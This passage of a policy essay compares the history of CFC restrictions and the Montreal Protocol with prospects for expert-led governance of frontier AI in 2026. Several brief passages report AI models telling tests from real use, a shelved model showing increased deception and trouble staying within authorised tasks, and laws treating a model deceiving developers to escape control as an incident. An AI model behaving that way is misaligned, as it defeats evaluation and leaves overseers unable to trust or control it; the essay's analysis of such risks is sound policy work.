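Each explanation predicts something different about the American ban, the European Community's decision not to ban the sprays in the 1970s, and the 1987 treaty.

| What mattered most | US spray ban | No European Community ban | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A like-minded expert network | Partial fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Framing of the evidence | Plausible, hard to test | Plausible, hard to test | Plausible, hard to test |
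| Formal assessments | Good fit on timing | Poor fit | Good fit, except for the size of the cut |
| National costs and benefits | Good fit | Partial fit | Good fit for the US |
| A legal duty to act | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit for the US |
| Advocates and publicity | Good fit for shoppers, weaker for officials | Good fit for Britain | Partial fit |

**The American ban.** Assessments explain the timing well, since the agencies announced a phase-out within weeks of the Academy's reports. But the agencies used the Academy's science without following its advice to put off the decision, which one would not expect if a united group of experts had been in charge. The wording of the Clean Air Act cannot explain the ban, since the agencies proposed it under other laws before that wording took effect. Low costs and publicity are both consistent with the ban, though the Senate's rejection of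 a ban in 1976 suggests that publicity had influenced shoppers more than politicians.

**The European Community did not ban the sprays.** By 1979 British and American models gave similar results, so differences in the official findings cannot explain why the United States had banned the sprays and Britain had not. Haas's account fits this case better, because he would not expect experts to have much influence where they lack shared tests of validity, and scientists in the two countries disagreed about how far to trust the models. Grundmann can point out that Europe had no campaigner like Rowland. British ministers also had the legal power to restrict sprays, but no duty comparable to the one Congress later gave the EPA.

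National costs and benefits only partly explain the European decision. Sprays made up a larger part of the CFC business there, so a ban would have cost producers more. But most Europeans were as vulnerable to skin cancer as most Americans, and many lived further north, where later models predicted larger ozone losses. Sunstein acknowledges that European governments may not have understood these costs and benefits. If so, Europe and the United States acted differently partly because of what their governments knew, which is closer to Haas's view than to Sunstein's main argument.

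The explanations all account reasonably well for why countries agreed to a treaty in 1987, but less well for why it required a 50 percent cut. In February 1987, after the main assessment had come out, Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought that a cut of only 10 to 20 percent was feasible over the next decade. Scientists compared the models again that year, which strengthened the case for more than a freeze, but the chemistry did not imply a cut of exactly 50 percent. That figure was a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European proposal for a freeze.

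Parson, whom Sunstein quotes, attributed the size of the cut mainly to a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months. Haas could count some of them as members of his community, but by then they were bargaining. They were also lucky. The European Community prepared its position in a small committee of past, present and future chairs. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, that committee could support stricter limits once Britain was no longer on it, though Britain could still block a decision in the full committee.

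Publicity probably helped too. Lang said that the American delegation cultivated journalists to raise public expectations and push reluctant governments towards larger cuts. But he was unsure whether this had changed European policy or whether the Europeans had reconsidered on their own. West Germany does not fit Grundmann's account well. He found only two reports in the German press in the weeks before the treaty, compared with eight in the New York Times alone. Yet by May 1987 the country was striving to eliminate CFCs by 2000, according to the headline of a *Nature* article that Haas cites. A few weeks of newspaper coverage is a crude measure, but West Germany does not seem to have needed much public concern to pursue a strong policy.

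### Can expert influence and public pressure be separated?

Much of the public pressure in the CFC case came from expert advice, so comparisons like these are wrong to treat the two as rival causes. Nobody could see or smell CFCs destroying ozone. Shoppers gave up sprays because they had learned from newspapers and television what chemists had calculated. The chemists therefore influenced policy in at least two ways. They convinced the federal task force and the Academy, and they worried shoppers, whose choices weakened the market for CFC sprays before the ban.

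Haas recognised this, writing that scientific findings reported in the news can capture the attention of the public and policymakers together and put pressure on both to act. People who cite him to show that experts can govern without the public therefore claim more than he did.

Experts were clearly necessary as a source of knowledge, because without atmospheric chemistry there would have been no petition, boycott or ban. This does not mean that any particular scientist was necessary. Stolarski and Cicerone had already worked out the chlorine cycle, and someone would probably have connected it with CFCs within a few years. The warning did not need an organised network either, since two chemists with little experience in atmospheric science produced it.

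Experts were not enough to bring about restrictions. British ministers had good scientific advice and did not ban the sprays. In the United States, the EPA's 1980 plan to limit all CFC production lapsed while the Academy's forecast of ozone loss was at its highest. Weak public interest was only one obstacle to the plan, so the episode does not show that public pressure would have changed the outcome.

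Public pressure may not have been necessary for the 1978 ban. The agencies justified the ban with the findings of the task force and the Academy, and they could have made the same case even if nobody had stopped buying sprays. Replacing the propellant was also cheap.

If sales had not fallen, the agencies would have faced an industry with more to lose. The ban would probably still have come, but later or with more exemptions. This is uncertain, because shoppers were already cutting back when the task force first recommended restrictions in June 1975.

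Dunlop describes a useful amendment to Haas by the negotiation scholar James Sebenius. Experts who agree with one another start with a "natural coalition" of believers and must bargain with other groups to turn it into a "winning coalition". In the 1970s the chemists' allies included the NRDC, Oregon's legislators, worried shoppers and companies like SC Johnson that could easily change propellants. In 1987 they included the State Department, nearly the whole Senate and, up to a point, DuPont. British scientists who worried about CFCs in the 1970s had hardly any such allies.

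## Is expert-led control of CFCs a model for governing AI?

The CFC case partly supports the idea that experts can get dangerous AI restricted, but less than it first seems to. Experts had more help from the public in the 1970s than in the popular story, and several things that made CFC sprays easy to restrict are not true of AI. Americans bought far fewer CFC sprays in the 1970s, although few seem to have been very alarmed. In 2026 most Americans say they are worried about AI, yet more and more people use it.

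The argument for treating CFCs as a model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts got CFCs restricted without public pressure.
2. The conditions that made this possible also hold for AI.
3. So experts can get dangerous AI restricted without public pressure.

The first premise is only partly true. Shoppers were buying fewer CFC sprays before the ban, so manufacturers had fewer sales to protect. The agencies could probably have justified the 1978 ban without that drop in sales, but when public attention faded in the early 1980s, the EPA's plan for wider limits lapsed. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that experts can get a hazard restricted when most people are only mildly worried and few object. Even with that premise, the conclusion follows only if AI is similar enough to CFCs.

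### Who has made the comparison

Luke Muehlhauser's forum post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) set out a hopeful argument, which he did not endorse, that political and business leaders would cope with human-level AI. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to this argument, AI would probably give visible signals before it became dangerous, because progress in fields such as vision and speech had mostly been smooth. Leaders who saw the signals would probably take safety measures, since their own lives would also be at risk. The measures would then work, partly because leaders can find the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes.

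Muehlhauser doubted each step. He thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that their measures would probably be insufficient, and that there was more than a 10 percent chance of no visible signals. He asked readers which historical events might show how leaders would respond, and suggested CFCs, along with nuclear weapons, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered the original question with "probably not".

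In the comments, Muehlhauser posted an extract from Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, whose lesson is almost the opposite of the one drawn by people who cite CFCs as a triumph of experts. Sunstein concluded that American public opinion matters greatly, at least when people act on it. Shoppers made CFC sprays less profitable, which softened the industry's opposition and encouraged companies to develop substitutes. He also thought the public had put a lot of pressure on Congress and the White House, but the evidence for that is weaker, at least in the 1970s, since senators voted down a ban by more than two to one. Sunstein was comparing only the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, and he warned against drawing general conclusions from two cases.

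Later writers have mostly applied the ozone story to problems other than AI. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) gives the public, the media and campaigners a prominent role. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, includes epistemic communities (networks of experts) among its lessons for today. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a blog post that ends with social media, gives the credit to a binding treaty that had trade sanctions and a fund for poorer countries. It says that "millions of people did not read scientific papers and switch to pump-action hairspray". Many Americans did switch a decade before the treaty, but after reading newspapers rather than scientific papers.

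### Do AI experts form an epistemic community?

Peter Haas expected experts to have the most influence when they share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. Of these four, AI experts come closest to agreeing on values. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many academics in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people can agree with that sentence and still disagree about how much benefit to give up for a small reduction in risk. The chemists of the 1970s had an easier choice, because the benefit at stake was mostly the convenience of spray deodorant.

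They agree much less about causes. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey predates nearly all the models now in use, so researchers may have changed their minds. In 1976, by contrast, most American specialists accepted that CFCs destroy ozone and argued about whether the loss would be closer to 2 percent or 20 percent.

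Chemists could also test their theory in stages. Balloon flights supported parts of it long before anyone could measure an ozone loss. AI researchers can similarly test for some dangers, such as whether a model can break into a computer system. They have more trouble testing whether a model would behave well when it has real power. One difficulty is that a model, unlike a CFC molecule, may behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 other experts, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

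The experts have no common policy aim either. Some want to stop training stronger models, some want government licences, and others think regulation would do more harm than good. The *International AI Safety Report* deliberately recommends no policy. The United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 and likewise asked it for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. This may help the report and the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree. The joint ozone assessment of 1986 had a similar benefit, but by then a group of American officials was ready to fight for a large cut in CFCs.

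*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that developers of the most capable models should adopt and publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. This modest step resembles the warning labels on CFC sprays more than the ban, since a company can publish its plans and still build the model.

Many AI experts also work for the companies they might want to restrict, though there does not seem to be a good count. The companies keep their strongest models internal, so their own staff know most about them. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. DuPont also had good atmospheric scientists, and two of them persuaded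 it to support limits in 1986. But Rowland and Molina worked at a university, and other academics could check their calculations without DuPont's permission. Outside AI researchers often cannot examine the model they would need to check.

### How the conditions compare

| Condition | CFC sprays in the 1970s | The most capable AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the mechanism and can test it | Mostly, by 1976 | For some dangers, such as hacking |
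| People can easily do without the product | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap substitutes exist | Yes | No safe equivalent |
| Few companies make it | Nineteen | About five |
| Delay costs little | Yes | Nobody knows |
| Buyers can refuse it | Yes | Apps, but hardly built-in AI |
| A country gains by acting alone | Yes, for the United States | Disputed |

**Producers.** AI's producers look easier to regulate than those of CFCs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies developing the most capable models. It suggests that with so few, the government could test the models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. But the testers would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model. Four officials could run the American CFC permit system because they only had to track quantities of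 gas.

The few AI companies also have more to lose than CFC producers did. In a blog post on why the Montreal Protocol is hard to copy for climate change, Jehn points out that CFCs were one chemical among many for their producers, whereas fossil fuel companies sell little else. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the fossil fuel companies, while Google, which has other large businesses, is closer to DuPont.

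**Uses and substitutes.** American agencies first restricted CFCs in products like hair spray and deodorant, and left refrigerators for later. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to restrict only the most powerful new models. Most people could probably do their everyday tasks with last year's model.

Paying customers tend to follow the newest AI model. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan et al., 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it from a rival or renewed their subscription rose by about 25 percent. A company that had to stop at its current model could therefore lose customers quickly, unless the same limit applied to its competitors. Hair spray makers did not face this risk from CFC limits, because few of their customers cared which gas was in the can.

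Developers also cannot remove the dangerous part of a model the way SC Johnson removed CFCs from its sprays. The skill that lets a model find and fix flaws in a program also helps it find flaws to attack. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can monitor how people use it, but these methods are imperfect.

**Delay.** The National Academy could calculate that a short delay in restricting CFCs would destroy very little additional ozone, so the government could be a little slow, or even wrong for a while, without doing much harm. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, because nobody knows when a model might become able to cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an evidence dilemma: governments may choose the wrong measures if they act early, but may be too late if they wait. Restrictions on AI could also delay medical and scientific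 discoveries, so society might lose much more by acting early than it did with sprays.

**Acting alone.** The United States stood to gain from limiting CFCs even if no other country joined in. American and Chinese companies train almost all of the most-used AI models, according to Roser's organisation, Our World in Data. American rules would reduce the danger from American models, including to Americans. But if the worry is that someone somewhere will build a system that nobody can control, one country's restraint can only delay that.

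Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has objected to slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. American CFC makers had a similar but milder worry about European rivals, though losing sales to them gave no foreign country a military advantage.

A treaty could reduce this problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that stayed out could not buy CFCs from members or sell them products made with CFCs. Jehn thinks such trade restrictions work poorly for climate change, because almost everything that countries trade involves fossil carbon. They may suit AI better, since the most capable models need advanced chips that only a few companies make. Some chips would still get past the controls, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December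 2026 Congress questioned the head of Nvidia, the leading chip designer, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

Some producers evaded the CFC treaty too. According to the Stimson Center, scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11 in 2018, and a campaign group later traced them to illegal production in China. Scientists could detect the emissions because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, although its chips need a lot of electricity and cooling.

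Jehn also describes the economist Scott Barrett's argument that if every country knew exactly how much pollution would cause a disaster, each would have a strong reason to keep to its share as long as the others did. If the limit is uncertain, each country is tempted to assume the most generous estimate, and together they go past the real limit. AI developers face the same temptation because they don't know how capable a model can safely become. Some people who want to learn from the ozone treaty therefore propose capability thresholds. If a model did well enough on certain tests, its developer could not release it without stronger safeguards. Like the 50 percent cut negotiated in Montreal, these thresholds would not come directly from the science, but they could help if the tests measure the right thing.

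### A worried public that keeps using AI

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

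Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, so the result does not depend on one poll's wording. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

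Without a good poll, nobody can directly compare worry about AI with worry about the ozone layer in the mid-1970s. But a politician who wants to restrict AI can point to a majority in both parties.

Worry about AI is less common elsewhere. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Concern about ozone was also strongest in a few rich countries. That was enough to start the restrictions because those countries made most of the CFCs, and the United States is at least as important in AI.

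Concern has not stopped people from using AI. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached a billion monthly users by June 2026, faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure may be too high because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of tasks they use it for.

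Someone can, without contradiction, find a chatbot useful and want the government to slow the development of more powerful systems, much as a driver can support speed limits. But AI companies face little of the pressure that shoppers put on the makers of CFC sprays.

### Have people boycotted AI?

The best-known boycott, QuitGPT, began in January 2026. Its organisers asked people to cancel ChatGPT because of OpenAI's government contracts and its leaders' political donations, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The boycott grew quickly at the end of February. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI accepted a contract with the Pentagon.

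On 28 February, Americans removed the ChatGPT app from their phones at about four times the usual rate, an increase of 295 percent, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. The article compares this with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". That probably means the number of removals normally changes by about 9 percent from one day to the next, because an app that lost 9 percent of its users every day would lose more than nine tenths of them within a month.

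Downloads fell by 13 percent and the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Even if every signer left for good, a service with a billion users would lose about 0.25 percent of them. By comparison, Americans cut their purchases of spray cans by about 20 percent in the 1970s.

The boycott might have had some lasting effect on OpenAI. In June ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time, but Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, links this to the growing popularity of Google's Gemini. According to PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT új felhasználói rekordja valójában az AI őrület lassulásának előjele* (2026), leaked figures from July showed that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. The planned date must therefore have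 been around January, before the Pentagon contract, so the boycott is not the main reason OpenAI missed it.

Many of the people who left ChatGPT moved to another chatbot. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) reports that Claude passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. Their switch rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demand, much as shoppers may have rewarded SC Johnson for dropping CFCs. But SC Johnson's new sprays no longer contained the ozone-destroying gas, whereas Claude is one of the most capable AI models in the world. A boycott over military contracts can shift money from one AI company to another without reducing the danger from AI in general.

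Ordinary customers could in principle put a lot of pressure on a single company, because they evidently find it easy to leave. Egan and colleagues found that only about 45 percent of OpenAI's new subscribers were still paying a year later, and the other large providers kept an even smaller share. They estimated that a provider that raised its price by 10 percent would lose about 46 percent of its paying users. But only 2.9 percent of American cardholders had paid for a major AI service by April 2026, so most users who left would not reduce a provider's subscription revenue.

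AI is also harder to avoid than CFC sprays, which shoppers in 1975 could simply choose not to buy. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that people who delete a chatbot will still meet AI in search engines, email, banking and maps. The article comes from a marketing firm, but the point is sound.

### What experts have achieved without a law

Safety staff inside the companies have had some influence. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. No law required this decision, and customers were not boycotting OpenAI to demand it. They did not have to wait long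 for a replacement, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development under certain conditions. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision when it organised a public statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. DuPont also kept making CFCs after conditionally promising in 1975 to stop. Both companies decided for themselves whether to keep their promises. But Anthropic had a reason that DuPont lacked in 1975, because a company that pauses alone might fall behind less careful rivals.

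Experts have also had some influence on the government. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the Trump administration's approach after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and disclosed how good it was at hacking. Until then, the administration had dismissed concerns about national security and mainly tried to override state AI laws. By December it was in effect approving advanced models before their release, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a White House task force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

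In another example from the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, and the National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade the standards. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings. Hardly anyone outside the field could have asked for the upgrade, because hardly anyone knew about the weaknesses. A few specialists identified a danger and officials responded within weeks, which is close to what people mean by expert-led governance. But the specialists were asking for stronger security, which didn't require anyone to give up a product.

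The next official can drop an informal arrangement, as the Reagan administration did with the EPA's plan for wider CFC limits.

### Where legislation stands

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, one member wanted to ban superintelligence and another was about to propose an AI "kill switch", but Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on either (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The same week, a Republican and a Democratic senator pressed congressional leaders to vote on their joint bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links their push to growing public alarm.

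By early December there were three more serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Main approach | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent testing, no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | New bill |
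| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, liability for developers | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. That resembles the cap on total CFC production that the EPA considered in 1980 more than the aerosol ban, because it would apply before anyone had decided how to use the product. The government could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The makers of CFC sprays had a similar time between the first official announcement in October 1976 and the final rule. Several generations of AI models could come out in that time.

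States have moved first, as Oregon did with aerosol sprays. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set rules for developers of frontier models. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it caused actual harm, such as a death, though they also count a model deceiving its developer to escape control. The federal draft does not require actual harm. The courts and Congress made a similar change in the 1970s, when they stopped requiring proof that pollution had already hurt someone. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but opposed it as written because it would have overridden state laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

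The new proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, mostly give the regulator powers. The CFC case suggests that a duty to act can matter more. British ministers had the power to restrict CFC sprays from 1974 but never used it. In the US, the EPA had a duty to act when harm could reasonably be expected, which let campaigners take a reluctant administration to court. If an AI law only allowed the government to block a dangerous model, the use of that power would depend on who was in office when the model appeared.

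### Hopeful and doubtful readings

The hopeful reading is that AI experts are in a stronger position than the chemists were. Rowland and Molina had only a calculation, with no observed damage, yet the government restricted most CFC sprays within four years. AI researchers can already show officials a model that breaks into computer systems. Muehlhauser's worry that there might be no visible signals looks less serious than it did in 2013, and the White House changed its position within months of seeing such a signal. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders, whereas DuPont took twelve years to support limits. Most Americans also already want the government to keep AI under control, so experts don't have to act without public support this time.

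A skeptic could accept all of this and still expect little. Visible signals persuade leaders to act, but those leaders may choose measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as audits and published safety plans. Banning CFC sprays cost little, whereas slowing AI would be expensive for some of the country's most valuable companies, and many officials believe it would help China. Company leaders who ask for rules may be sincere, but they keep building stronger models while they wait. And those companies lose no sales when people worry about AI but still use it every day.

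Both readings could be right about different restrictions. Experts may well be able to get agreement on testing, on reporting, and on delaying any model that fails an obvious safety test, because these measures cost relatively little and most people support them. Limiting how capable AI may become is more like phasing out CFCs from refrigerators than from hair spray. The refrigerator phase-out required a treaty, substitutes, the alarming discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the support of the largest manufacturer, and it came more than a decade after the first warning.
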